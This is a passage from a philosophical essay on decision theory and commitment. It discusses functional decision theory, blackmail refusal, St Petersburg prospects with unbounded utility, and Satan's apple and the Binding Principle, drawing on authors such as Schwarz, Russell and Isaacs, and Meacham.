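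The charge of vagueness matters for the ceiling. MacAskill observes that a predictor needn't model anyone's reasoning and might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. On the most natural reading of functional decision theory, such a prediction is a mere correlation, like the lesion, and the agent should ignore it. If the predictor in Bomb had worked this way, the ceiling would drop from nearly $10²⁶ to $100, the price of the other box. MacAskill finds it incredible that so much could depend on the line between a predictor and a correlation. If dependence comes in degrees, the ceiling would instead fall gradually, as it does in counterfactual mugging when the predictor becomes less accurate. But Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general method for determining what depends on an agent's decision procedure.

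### A theory of commitment

MacAskill suggests that defenders of functional decision theory are really asking which kind of agent to be. He would use causal decision theory both to answer that question and to assess acts. He agrees with Parfit that, in the hitchhiker case, a rational disposition can lead to an irrational act.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* develops this suggestion. It proposes that readers make "the great commitment", which is to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed themselves to doing. Someone who succeeds will pay the driver, refuse most blackmail and take Left in Bomb, as an updateless agent would, but she need not call these acts rational. On this reading, decision theory is about which choices are rational, and commitment theory is about how people should make their future selves choose irrationally. The author does not ultimately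 accept this reading, but recommends it to people who find functional decision theory absurd.

The post tells Bomb as a story. The agent weeps, curses the predictor and reaches for the safe box, but finds she cannot take it because that would betray her past self. If she really cannot, the great commitment is a form of binding. If she can, she still needs a reason to choose to burn. The reason the post gives is loyalty to her past self, which would have to matter more to her than the rest of her life. Its author accepts that nobody knows whether a person could carry the commitment this far.

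In this case, it makes little difference whether she could. If her resolve would fail at the sight of a bomb, a predictor this good would expect her to take Right, so she would find a bomb in Left and pay the 100 dollars. Being resolute in Bomb can therefore save her at most 100 dollars, although she might have to accept a loss almost 10²⁴ times as large.

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai objects to giving up the word "rational" so easily. He would rather look for an account on which people should always do what is rational, and he thinks it is too early to conclude that there is none. The reframing seems to shift the disagreement without resolving it. Both sides can now agree that the policy was worth adopting, but someone who has adopted it and now faces the bomb still wants to know what to do.

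### Newcomb's Revenge

According to the post, the great commitment is tautologically good, since it covers only what it would be good to have committed oneself to. What that includes depends on which predictors the agent is likely to meet. Schwarz shows this with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes are the same as in the original Newcomb's problem, but a demon has tried to find out what the agent would do in that original problem. The demon leaves box B empty if she would take one box there and puts a million dollars in it if she would take two.

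Functional decision theorists agree that everybody should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. But an agent who takes one box in the original problem gets only $1,000 in the revenge version, while an agent who takes two gets $1,001,000. If both predictors are perfect, a disposition to take one box gains $999,000 in the original problem and loses $1,000,000 in the revenge version. The disposition is therefore worth having only if the original problem is at least about 0.1 per cent more likely than the revenge version. Schwarz thinks both are far-fetched and sees no reason to think either is more likely.

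Yudkowsky and Soares claim success only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does in the problem at hand. Newcomb's Revenge is unfair by this standard, because the demon rewards people for what they would do in a different problem. Schwarz replies that both predictors give a million dollars to people with a disposition they favour. Even if the distinction is sound, it doesn't make unfair demons any rarer, and someone choosing a disposition should care how often she will meet each kind of predictor.

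A reader of Schwarz's post replies, more convincingly, that life is full of situations like Newcomb's problem. People constantly decide whether to trust each other by predicting what the other would do, and they reward those who wouldn't exploit them. Few people reward strangers for being untrustworthy. Schwarz answers that people also care about integrity, fairness and their reputation, so most have ordinary reasons to cooperate and don't need a new decision theory. Still, the reader is probably right that a disposition to cooperate helps people more often than it hurts them.

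It is much harder to say this about Bomb, because nobody has experience of predictors who place bombs. A demon who gives 100 dollars to people who would take Right is no stranger than one who spares people who would take Left. If the two are equally likely, a policy of taking Left has no expected gain, so it isn't worth any risk of burning. An updateless agent who considers the matter from a sufficiently general standpoint might therefore take Right. The ceiling of 10²⁶ dollars assumes a standpoint from which she already knows she will meet MacAskill's predictor and not the opposite kind.

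Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, adds the case of a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If that theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So, according to the theory, he should have children, even though he already exists. He should accept misery up to the value he places on existing, multiplied by the chance that his father's decision depended on the same procedure.

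### Refusing blackmail

Blackmail is the most practical application of these theories. Suppose a blackmailer will threaten to expose a man's secret only if the threat is likely to work. If the blackmailer can tell that the man would refuse to pay, he probably won't threaten him. Schwarz agrees that it is useful to be someone who would refuse. But suppose the blackmailer threatens him anyway, exposure would ruin him, and a single payment of one dollar would prevent it. The man will never be in this position again, so refusing would not deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks he would be insane not to pay.

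How far a policy of refusal should go depends on how well it prevents threats. Let d be the sum demanded and L the loss from exposure. Let k be the chance that a man who would pay receives a threat, and m the chance that a man who would refuse receives one anyway. Paying blackmailers has an expected cost of kd, and refusing them has an expected cost of mL. So refusing is the better policy as long as

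L < dk/m

If the blackmailer threatens exactly those he expects to pay, and is right 90 per cent of the time, k is 0.9 and m is 0.1. The man should accept exposure only if it costs him less than 9 times the demand. If the blackmailer makes one mistake in a million, the man should accept a loss of up to almost a million times the demand. In Schwarz's example, he would refuse to pay $1 even if exposure cost him $999,000.

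A man who refuses and receives a threat anyway may have met a blackmailer who misjudged him, or one who threatens everybody. Both cases count towards m. If one blackmailer in ten threatens everyone and the others never make a mistake, the ceiling is ten times the demand. The man would do better with a policy of paying only those who threaten everyone, if he could recognise them, but then every blackmailer would have a reason to pretend to be one of them.

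Schwarz suggests pride as a different way to deter blackmail. If a man would rather ruin himself and the blackmailer than submit, he prefers to refuse, so refusing is rational under causal decision theory. Schwarz thinks evolution may have given people such feelings because they are useful. The proud man's refusal has a different limit, which is how much his pride is worth to him. If it is worth 50,000 dollars, he will refuse to pay one dollar only when exposure would cost him less than 50,001 dollars, however good the blackmailer is at predicting people.

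Some letters look like blackmail but contain no threat. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a homeowner has heard a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her a million dollars. An honest predictor finds out whether she does, and writes to her in just two cases: she has no termites and will pay him 1,000 dollars on reading the letter, or she has termites and will not pay. An evidential decision theorist pays, because everyone who receives the letter and pays turns out to have no termites. But paying does not affect whether she has termites. If the chance of having them is p, people who would refuse lose 1,000,000p on average, all of it from termite damage, and people who would pay lose 1,000(1 − p) more.

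Real threats are harder to resist when the blackmailer can also commit himself. Suppose a new mayor plans to have a hypnotist make him incapable of giving in to blackmail. Paying the local crime boss would cost him 10, and exposure would cost him 100. The boss would gain 20 from payment and lose 1 by carrying out his threat. Before the mayor's appointment, the boss has himself hypnotized so that he is certain to blackmail the mayor whatever the mayor does, and he sends the mayor a video of the session. Now k and m are both 1, and the ceiling equals the demand. The mayor should pay, because hypnosis would only guarantee that he loses 100 instead of 10.

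Committing first may not be enough to win, though this case seems to suggest that it is. The boss may have chosen hypnosis only because he predicted that the mayor would pay after seeing the video. If the mayor had been known to refuse even blackmailers who had committed themselves, the boss would not have tried to blackmail him. An updateless mayor might therefore follow a policy of refusing, even though the boss committed first.

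The boss can reason in the same way. He can adopt a policy of committing himself whatever he predicts about the mayor, hoping that the mayor will foresee this and pay. If both men follow their policies, the mayor loses 100 and the boss loses 1, which is the worst result for each. They cannot avoid this by each waiting to see what the other will do, because both would wait forever, like two computer programs that each simulate the other before answering. The mayor's ceiling therefore depends on whether the boss's policy responds to his own, which he cannot learn from the formula.

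## Prospects with infinite expected value

An agent whose utility has no upper bound can face prospects with infinite expected value. Keeping a commitment may require her to turn one down, and her loss is then greater than any finite amount.

The standard example is the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and if the first head comes on toss n, the player receives 2ⁿ dollars. She has a 1/2 chance of 2 dollars, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. The expected value is

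1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite, although every possible prize is finite.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, ask what a woman called Lin should pay for a ticket to the game if each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last. (If she valued money by its square root, prizes of 4ⁿ dollars would have the same effect.) A shorter game, which pays nothing unless a head comes within the first n tosses, is worth n dollars to her. The full game never pays less than the shorter one and sometimes pays more, so it is worth more than n dollars for every n. But it always pays a finite sum, so it isn't worth an infinite amount of money either. If Lin had something worth more to her than every finite sum, such as true love, she would do better to keep it than to trade it for the ticket. The ticket is therefore worth more to her than any prize it could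 pay, and it has no fair price.

### Swapping one ticket for another

Suppose Lin holds ticket A and learns that it has paid 16 dollars. A dealer offers her ticket B, for a new game with another coin, in return for the 16 dollars plus 100 more. She accepts because B is worth more to her than any finite sum. She would also have given up A's winnings plus 100 dollars if A had paid a million, so she ends up with B − 100 whatever A pays.

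Before Lin knew A's result, A and B were equally good because they offered the same prizes with the same chances, so A was better than B − 100. She has exchanged her ticket for a worse one by accepting a trade that would have looked good to her whatever result she had learned.

This isn't yet a money pump in the strict sense, because there is about a 1.5 per cent chance that B pays over 100 dollars more than A, which would leave Lin better off for swapping. Russell and Isaacs turn it into a sure loss by adding an earlier choice, in which Lin can pay 50 dollars to avoid meeting the dealer and hearing A's result. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would swap after hearing it, so she is choosing between A − 50 and B − 100, and she pays the 50 dollars. She is then 50 dollars poorer than if she had heard the result and kept A, however the coins land.

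A naive Lin loses money in a different way. A stranger in Long Beach offers her his ticket B plus 100 dollars for her ticket A, and she spends 50 dollars on a ride to meet him. When she arrives, she learns that B has paid 16 dollars. Her own ticket is still undecided and is now worth far more to her than 116 dollars, so she refuses the swap and has lost the 50 dollars she spent on the ride. She would have refused whatever B had paid.

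### Keeping A whatever it pays

If Lin is resolute, she decides beforehand to keep A whatever it pays. She then hears the result for free, turns the dealer down, and avoids ending up with B − 100.

This solution is odd, however. Whatever the result, whether she has 16 dollars, 64 or a million when the dealer makes his offer, she turns down a prospect of infinite expected value. By her own reckoning at the time, each refusal costs her more than any finite sum, yet the policy of refusing saves her only 100 dollars.

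Nothing like this can happen when expected values are finite, because the ex ante value of a plan is then the average of its ex post values, weighted by their probabilities. The hitchhiker's plan to pay looks bad in town but good in the desert, because the desert calculation also includes the case in which he never gets a lift. Lin's calculation leaves out no such case, yet swapping is better given every result that A could have and worse overall.

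Russell and Isaacs think resolute choice amounts to "giving up". In their view, it requires Lin to ignore decision theory in every choice except her choice of a plan. Gustafsson's objection, that a past plan gives an agent no reason to act, also applies.

McClennen's and Gauthier's tests give strange results here. Suppose Lin could have paid 50 dollars to avoid the news. Without resolve she would have paid, and since A paid out 16 dollars, she would now be down 34 dollars. Keeping the 16 leaves her better off than that, so resolve passes both tests, even though it means giving up a prospect of infinite expected value. The cost ceiling is then infinite. But suppose nobody had offered to spare her the news. Without resolve she would have swapped and would now hold B − 100, which she prefers to 16 dollars, so resolve fails both tests and the ceiling is zero. It is hard to see why an offer she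 turned down should make so much difference to what she ought to do now.

### A game with a last toss

The oddity disappears if the game has to end. Suppose it stops after 200 tosses and pays nothing if none of them lands heads. A and B are then worth 200 dollars each. Always keeping A is worth 200 dollars, and always swapping is worth 100.

Lin would do neither. Once she knows A's result, she compares it with B − 100, which is now worth exactly 100 dollars, and swaps only if A has paid less than that. She swaps in 63 cases out of 64, which adds 63/64 × 100, or about 98 dollars, to the value of her plan. In the remaining case A has paid at least 128 dollars, and she keeps it. The chance of these large prizes adds 194 dollars. Her plan is therefore worth about 292 dollars, and she needs no resolve to follow it. She would not pay to avoid the news, since hearing it is worth about 92 dollars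 to her. Always keeping A would cost her the same amount.

Longer games follow the same pattern.

| Tosses allowed | Always keep A | Always swap | Swap only when B − 100 is worth more | Chance of keeping A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 100 | 292 | 1 in 64 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,889 | 1 in 512 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 999,900 | 1,999,879 | 1 in 524,288 |

As the game gets longer, Lin keeps A less and less often, but the rare prizes she keeps still make up at least half of the value of her plan. In the infinite game, no prize is large enough for her to keep, so she always swaps and loses that value. An infinite game therefore differs in kind from a very long one, and what Lin should do in a very long game doesn't settle what she should do in an infinite one.

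### No best rule for swapping

In the infinite game, Lin could still follow the sensible plan from the finite game and resolve to swap only when A pays less than 100 dollars. When A pays 64 dollars or less, this plan gives her B − 100, which she values above any finite sum. In all other cases she keeps A, so the plan is better than always keeping A.

By the same reasoning, she should also swap when A pays 128 dollars. The new plan differs from the old one only in that case, where it gives her B − 100 instead of 128 dollars. She can go on to 256, 512 and so on, and each higher threshold is better than the one before. But always swapping, with no threshold, is worse than never swapping.

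So the resolute Lin who always keeps A hasn't found the best plan, and there is no best plan. She faces the same difficulty as someone offered Satan's apple, who gains from each further slice but must not eat them all. She might settle on swapping whenever A pays less than a million dollars. She would then refuse the dealer only once in about 524,000 games, but she could not explain why she hadn't set the threshold at two million.

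Suppose Lin could buy a device that holds her to her plans. Without one, she will always swap and end up with B − 100. A device that made her keep A whatever it paid would be worth up to 100 dollars, because at that price she would have A − 100, which is exactly as good as B − 100. A device that stopped her from swapping only when A paid over a million would be worth any finite sum, because her plan would then beat always keeping A by an infinite expected difference, and subtracting a finite price leaves that difference infinite. In this case the gain from being able to commit oneself is unlimited, even though the device would almost never have to do anything. After buying it, Lin should pay any finite sum again to have the threshold doubled.

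### How far the hitchhiker is a guide

In *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment*, St Jules compares sticking with the best St Petersburg prospect on offer to taking one box in Newcomb's problem and paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. In each case the agent will later want to break her own rule. He suggests that the problem may be choosing each act separately by its expected utility, rather than having unbounded utility.

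Both cases involve a reversal of preference, but the comparison makes Lin's problem look easier than it is. The traveller gives up 1,000 dollars for a rescue worth 100,000, and he has a best policy, which is to pay. Lin gives up an infinite expectation to avoid a loss of 100 dollars, and always sticking with A is worse than a rule with exceptions. If she swaps, she loses by her own earlier standard, even if nobody else predicts her choice or cares about it.

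St Jules finds precommitments messy. He also admits that he may be generalising from one case, since he doesn't know whether precommitments would fix the other problems with unbounded utility. He prefers a bounded utility function because there are formal proofs that it works, at least in idealised situations.

### When every answer points the same way

Russell and Isaacs trace Lin's trouble to her preferences. Leonard Savage proposed the Sure Thing Principle, which applies to questions with finitely many possible answers. If an agent would like one option at least as much as another whichever answer is true, she should like it at least as much before she knows the answer. If she would also strictly prefer it given some answer that has a positive probability, she should strictly prefer it beforehand. Russell and Isaacs extend this to questions with an infinite list of possible answers, and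 call the result the Countable Sure Thing Principle.

Lin cannot satisfy this principle. She prefers B given any result for A, and she prefers A given any result for B, so she would have to prefer B to A and also A to B.

Lin might reply that a principle which works for finite lists needn't work for infinite ones. Russell and Isaacs answer that the usual reasons for accepting the principle don't depend on how many answers there are. People who violate the finite principle can end up with a plan that is certain to turn out worse than another available plan, and so can Lin. They may also pay to avoid free information, as she does. Questions with infinitely many answers are also ordinary, such as what someone will see when they look out of a window.

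They take another argument, about advice, from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. Suppose a friend who shares Lin's beliefs and values learns A's result. He is not allowed to tell her the result, but he can advise her. It seems that she should follow his advice, since he shares her views and knows more. She already knows that he will advise her to swap. Yet if she had to decide before he spoke, she would keep A.

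Some philosophers reject this way of assessing an agent. They think that a person's choices at different times are like the choices of different people, so each can be rational even if together they lead to a loss. Russell and Isaacs reply that this objection would equally undermine the argument for Savage's finite principle. That seems right, but one could give up both arguments, and Russell and Isaacs admit that some serious philosophers do.

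### McGee's bets

The philosopher Vann McGee had already argued against unbounded utility in *An airtight Dutch book* (1999). A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable but that together guarantee her a loss. Yudkowsky's *Trust in Bayes* works through a version of McGee's Dutch book in which the stakes are units of utility and the payoffs depend on when a fair coin first lands tails.

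| Bet | The agent loses | The agent wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first tail is on toss 1 | 3 if it is on toss 2 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 4 if it is on toss 2 | 9 if it is on toss 3 | +0.125 |
| 3 | 10 if it is on toss 3 | 21 if it is on toss 4 | +0.0625 |
| 4 | 22 if it is on toss 4 | 45 if it is on toss 5 | +0.03125 |

The series goes on forever. Each bet is worth taking, and so is any finite number of them. But if she takes them all, she loses 1 overall, no matter which toss gives the first tail. If it comes on toss 3, for example, she wins 9 on the second bet and loses 10 on the third.

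Yudkowsky denies that this shows anything wrong with unbounded utility. The expected value of the first N bets approaches +0.5 as N grows, while the value of taking every bet is −1. Since the value of taking every bet differs from the limit of the finite values, he sees no reason why a rational agent should choose in the infinite case as she does in the finite ones. She could take a large number of bets and stop. No number is best, but the same is true if someone offers you as many dollars as you name.

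In a comment on the essay, Neel Krishnaswami objects that people calculate expected values to decide what to do. If utility is bounded, he argues, the expected value of the whole series equals the sum of the expected values of the bets, so an agent who accepts each good bet cannot go wrong. Someone with unbounded utility lacks this guarantee and has to call a sure loss rational.

Yudkowsky's reply works better against McGee's bets than against the swap of A for B. McGee's bets require an infinite series of choices, and one can excuse an agent for choosing a plan that another plan beats if the same is true of every plan. Lin, however, makes at most two choices, and no plan is certain to do better than hearing A's result and keeping A. If she pays 50 dollars to avoid hearing the result, she is certain to do worse than if she had followed that plan.

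### Lotteries that are better than themselves

Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* reaches a similar conclusion without any sequence of choices. He assumes an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last, so that an even chance of the next outcome is always better than the certainty of the current one. This contradicts his other assumption, that replacing each part of a lottery with something better makes the whole lottery better.

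Suppose a lottery gives a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of 1 dollar, a 1/8 chance of 3 dollars, a 1/16 chance of 9 dollars, and so on, with the prize tripling each time. Now suppose each outcome, including nothing, is replaced with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up. Every replacement is an improvement, since an even chance of 1 dollar is better than nothing, an even chance of 3 dollars is better than 1 dollar, and so on. But the new lottery also gives a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of 1 dollar, a 1/8 chance of 3 dollars, and so on, so the original lottery would have to be better than itself.

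If outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, the contradiction is worse. Suppose a lottery has a 1/2 chance of losing 3, a 1/4 chance of winning 9, a 1/8 chance of losing 27, a 1/16 chance of winning 81, and so on. If we pair the loss of 3 with the win of 9, the loss of 27 with the win of 81, and so on, each pair is a good bet, so the whole lottery seems better than nothing. If we instead leave the loss of 3 by itself and pair the win of 9 with the loss of 27, and so on, every part is bad, so the same lottery seems worse than nothing.

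A commitment could have this structure if both the benefits it might bring and the sacrifices it might require grew without limit. There would then be no fact about whether the commitment was worth making, and the formula for the ex ante ceiling would yield no value.

Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to give up unbounded utility. But he points out that people may simply have unbounded preferences, in which case they can't dismiss them as they would a mistaken assumption. For someone determined to keep such preferences, he suggests the drastic step of no longer using probabilities to describe uncertainty.

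### Bounding utility

A bound on utility removes Lin's problem. Suppose she values money in proportion to its amount up to 2²⁰ dollars, a little over a million, and more makes no difference to her. The first twenty possible prizes each add 1 dollar to the value of a ticket, and all the later ones together add 1 more. The ticket is therefore worth 21 dollars, and she would never pay 100 dollars for another. Each doubling of the bound adds 1 dollar to this value. With a bound of 2²⁰⁰ dollars, which is more than 10⁶⁰, a ticket is worth only 201 dollars, and she will behave much as she does in the game that stops after 200 tosses.

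Not everyone thinks that rational people must have such a bound. Russell and Isaacs report that McGee himself found the idea implausible. It implies that there is some future time from which a thousand years of perfect happiness would be worth less to you than a Snickers bar today. They also discuss a man like Methuselah who would give up a dollar for any chance, however small, of a long enough life. His preferences seem harmless, but someone could use them to build a St Petersburg prospect. Yudkowsky objects that at some point a bounded agent will prefer a 50 per cent chance of something wonderful to a 49.99 per cent chance of something incomparably better.

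These objections rely on intuition, and Russell and Isaacs warn that people have poor intuitions about large numbers. In one experiment, people were willing to pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000. But this is also a reason to distrust the intuition that nobody should give up a lot for a tiny chance of a vast reward. Russell and Isaacs end by saying they aren't sure what to think.

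They also prove that an agent can avoid Lin's difficulties by meeting a condition weaker than a bound. Her preferences must not contain an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the one before, relative to some fixed starting point. This condition allows some things to be infinitely better than others. Maggie, for example, might prefer any chance of a trip to the aquarium, however small, to a guaranteed trip to the park, and consider the park only when her chances of the aquarium are equal. No single scale of numbers can represent her preferences, but they are consistent. Someone could rank keeping her word above any amount of money in the same way. So the arguments against unbounded utility don't rule out absolute priority, as long as the agent's scale has a top level and each level is bounded.

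### Restricting the prospects or changing the axioms

Another reply keeps unbounded utility but denies that anyone faces a St Petersburg prospect. According to a comment on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, unbounded utility is harmless if extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. For instance, if the chance of winning 2ⁿ dollars were proportional to 1/4ⁿ instead of 1/2ⁿ, the expected value would be finite. If all of an agent's prospects have finite expected value, she can combine any finite number of them, or learn anything to which she gave a positive probability, and still never face a prospect with infinite expected value.

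However, she must be completely certain, because if she thinks there is even one chance in a trillion that the dealer runs a true St Petersburg game, her expected winnings are a trillionth of infinity, which is still infinite. A reader of St Jules's post objects that Savage's axioms require preferences about physically impossible acts. St Jules concedes that this makes the axioms stronger than he had said, but answers that people who call something physically impossible usually mean only that it is extremely unlikely, because they could be wrong about physics.

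One can also change the axioms. *Utility need not be bounded* describes a revision of Savage's system that allows unbounded utility. It admits the St Petersburg game, though with a lesser status, and excludes worse-behaved games, such as one in which every other prize is a loss. The post compares this with mathematics, where some curves have no well-defined area under them but nobody concludes that numbers must have a limit.

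A commenter objects that some people do give these wilder games a positive probability and have preferences about them. Leaving such games out makes the problem easier, just as one could avoid a proof that no voting system is perfect by ignoring awkward elections. The author replies that Savage's own axioms exclude even more. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Savage proved that utility must be bounded. It is less useful to someone who holds A and must decide whether to swap it for B − 100, because both have infinite expected utility.

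If she treated all infinite prospects as equally good, she would lose nothing, by her own standards, when she ended up with B − 100. But she would also be indifferent between a 99 per cent chance of playing the game and a 1 per cent chance, and she would have no reason to pick up an extra 100 dollars while holding a ticket. Most people would rather have a bounded utility function than accept these consequences.

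### What such a commitment could require

If the gain from a commitment has infinite expected value, the ex ante formula sets no ceiling on its cost. G(1 − q)/q is infinite whenever the chance of a test, q, is below 1, so even a commitment that will probably be tested is worth making at any finite cost. This is unlimited cost in the stronger sense, and a finite value for integrity or anything else on the same scale cannot offset it.

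Keeping a precommitment may harm other people. Suppose a woman values every life equally, however many there are, and a powerful being offers to play a St Petersburg game with lives. If the first head comes on toss n, it will save 2ⁿ people who would otherwise die. In return, she must promise to kill a million others. The expected number of lives saved is infinite, so by her own values she should promise. But the chance that the game will save at least a million people is only one in 524,288, so she can be practically certain that she will kill more people than the being saves.

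Under Gauthier's baseline test, whether she should keep her promise depends on when she learns the result. If she has to kill before the coin is tossed, keeping the promise still has infinite expected value, so she should keep it. If she has to kill afterwards, she may know that the being has saved eight people. She is then no longer bound by the promise, because killing a million would leave things far worse than if she had promised nothing. Under Gauthier's 1984 view or an updateless theory, she is still bound, because the promise was worth making. Both views imply that she should kill any finite number of people for the sake of a game that has already ended and saved eight.

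If her utility is bounded, the game has only finite value to her. If she values lives equally up to ten billion, which is more than the number of people now alive, and gives no value to any beyond that, the game is worth about 34 lives to her. She should then refuse to promise to kill a million people, or even 35. Doubling the bound would raise the game's value by one life.

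## Infinitely many choices and the power to bind oneself

Bounding utility solves Lin's problems with infinite prospects, but an agent with bounded utility can still end up with a terrible outcome because she cannot commit herself. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) describes such a case, called Satan's apple. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Eve may take any she likes. She eats whatever she takes, but she must leave the Garden of Eden if and only if she takes infinitely many pieces. She cares most about staying in the Garden and, after that, about eating as much apple as possible.

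Satan advises Eve to think about one piece at a time. If she is going to take only finitely many of the others, taking piece 1 gives her more apple at no risk. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, she will have to leave the Garden whether or not she takes piece 1, so she is still better off with the extra apple. Taking piece 1 is therefore better whatever else she does. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and has to leave.

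Arntzenius and colleagues only rank the outcomes, but Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns them numerical values. The first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2 to Eve, the second is worth 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on, while having to leave is worth −10. Taking the first n pieces is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and taking them all, which forces her to leave, is worth 1 − 10 = −9. If Eve could bind herself to stop after ten pieces, she would get about 0.999 instead of −9. No plan could gain her as much as 10 over taking every piece, so the power to bind herself has a finite value. She still needs that power even though all her outcomes lie between −10 and 1.

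The case requires infinitely many choices, and Eve completes them by making each in half the time of the one before. If the apple had a thousand pieces and she had to leave only if she took them all, she would take 999 and refuse the last without needing a commitment.

### No best place to stop

Satan's argument fails if Eve has to decide about the whole apple at once. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her to someone dressing for a party who owns a pair of green trousers that go better with everything else she owns than any other pair does. If she has finitely many possible outfits, one must be at least as good as all the rest, and it must include the green trousers, because wearing them would improve any outfit without them. But Eve has no best set of pieces, because she loses the Garden if she takes infinitely many and can improve any finite set by adding another piece. So although each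 piece is worth adding, she need not choose a set that contains them all.

There is also no right answer to how many pieces Eve should take. Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a person whom God allows to choose any finite lifespan. If extra years add less and less, so that the total value of a life has an upper limit, the person can get very close to that limit by asking for a very long life. If every year adds the same amount, there is no such limit, and one can say only that a longer life is a better choice than a shorter one. With Meacham's numbers, Eve's choice is of the first kind. After ten pieces, the rest of the apple is worth only 1/1024 to her, so it hardly matters where she stops after that, as long as she does stop.

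### How reliable binding has to be

When the pieces come one at a time, Eve can foresee all her later choices and still have reason to take the piece in front of her, provided that taking it won't influence those choices. So she need not be making the same mistake as a man in Purgatory in another of their cases. God offers him two days in Heaven in return for one day in Hell, and he accepts. Each time he comes out of Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell, and he accepts again, so he never gets to Heaven. He goes wrong by judging each offer without asking which later ones he will accept.

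Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if Eve cannot bind herself, and is sure that her present choice has no influence on later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece. She could plan to stop after a million pieces, but when she got there, the next piece would be worth taking too.

To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues have an infinite series of advisers decide for Eve. Each sits in a separate cubicle, decides about one piece, and wants only what is best for her. Adviser 37 cannot influence the others. If they have already decided, his refusal would only deprive Eve of some apple, so he should take his piece. The same is true of every other adviser. An evidential decision theorist might refuse, because his refusal would be evidence that advisers like him had refused too. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, reject this reasoning.

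Strong willpower would not save Eve either. Suppose she has resolved to take no more pieces, and at each later piece has only a one in ten million chance of giving in, independently of the others. Since infinitely many pieces remain, with probability 1 she will give in infinitely often and lose the Garden. To save her, the binding has to be irrevocable or become more reliable quickly enough. For example, if the chance of giving in started at one in ten million and halved with each piece, the chance that she would ever give in would be at most two in ten million.

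They contrast her with Fred, who has to say "0" or "1" infinitely many times and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time. An ordinary intention to say "1" is enough for him, and they think he would be irrational not to form it if he could. Even a weak intention would do, since he would still be certain to win if he had a 1 per cent chance of acting on it each time, independently. But Fred gives up nothing by acting on his intention, while Eve has to refuse a piece she wants every time.

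### The Binding Principle

Arntzenius and colleagues do not think that Eve's ruin counts against causal decision theory. In their view, she chooses rationally throughout and suffers because she lacks the ability to bind herself. Unlike Ulysses, she would need this ability even if her values never changed. They also reject the idea that her choices are individually rational but irrational as a whole. They argue that people face one decision at a time, and that a rule about whole patterns of choice would not motivate anyone to choose differently.

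Meacham turns this defence into a general principle, which he calls the Binding Principle. If a theory of choice has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, that result does not count against the theory.

He points out that "binding" could mean having either extra options or extra willpower. An agent with extra options can pick any strategy for her future choices and go straight to the outcome it would have led to, while an agent with extra willpower always carries out her plans. The philosopher Alexander Pruss uses the word to mean choosing a strategy and sticking to it "no matter what", which he thinks is a good way to deal with Satan's apple. But the Binding Principle has to be about extra options. If Eve follows causal decision theory at every choice, willpower cannot help her, because she would depart from the theory as soon as she refused a piece. The theory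 does permit her to bind herself if that is one of her options.

Meacham then shows how the principle would affect other disputes. Evidential decision theorists argue that their greater winnings in Newcomb's problem support their theory. One reply is that they do badly in other cases, such as the version with two transparent boxes.

In another example, from Frank Arntzenius, the Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90 per cent chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 dollar or loses 2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 or loses 1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the gambler whether she will win it. A causal decision theorist ignores the prediction and bets on the Yankees, for an expected gain of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.70 dollars a game. An evidential decision theorist always bets on the Red Sox, since a winning bet on them pays more and a losing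 one costs less. Over the ten games, the causal decision theorist can expect to gain 7 dollars and the evidential decision theorist to lose 7.

Under the Binding Principle, neither example counts against evidential decision theory. An evidential decision theorist who could bind herself would commit to taking one box before looking inside, and to betting on the Yankees before hearing the prediction. But binding doesn't help a causal decision theorist in the original Newcomb's problem if the predictor filled the boxes before she was born, because she can't influence the prediction. So the principle that Arntzenius and his co-authors use to defend causal decision theory strengthens a well-known argument for evidential decision theory, and undermines Arntzenius's own reply to that argument.

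The principle would also excuse a theory for failing by its own standards. Judged by causal decision theory, Eve would do far better to follow some other rule under which she took only the first hundred pieces. The principle would excuse this failure, which might otherwise seem a reason to look for another theory, because Eve could do just as well by following causal decision theory if she had the power to bind herself.

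Another dispute concerns a man who must choose between going to Damascus and Aleppo. Death, who is almost always right, has predicted which city he will be in tomorrow and will wait for him there. As the man becomes more confident that he will go to Aleppo, he also becomes more confident that Death will be there, so Damascus looks better under causal decision theory.

In a version by Reed Richter, he starts halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still outside. He is tired and thirsty. Each time he makes progress towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there and turns round. He wanders for four hours and then hurries to whichever city is nearer. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk there, so under the Binding Principle the four hours he wastes are no objection to causal decision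 theory.

### Why Meacham rejects it

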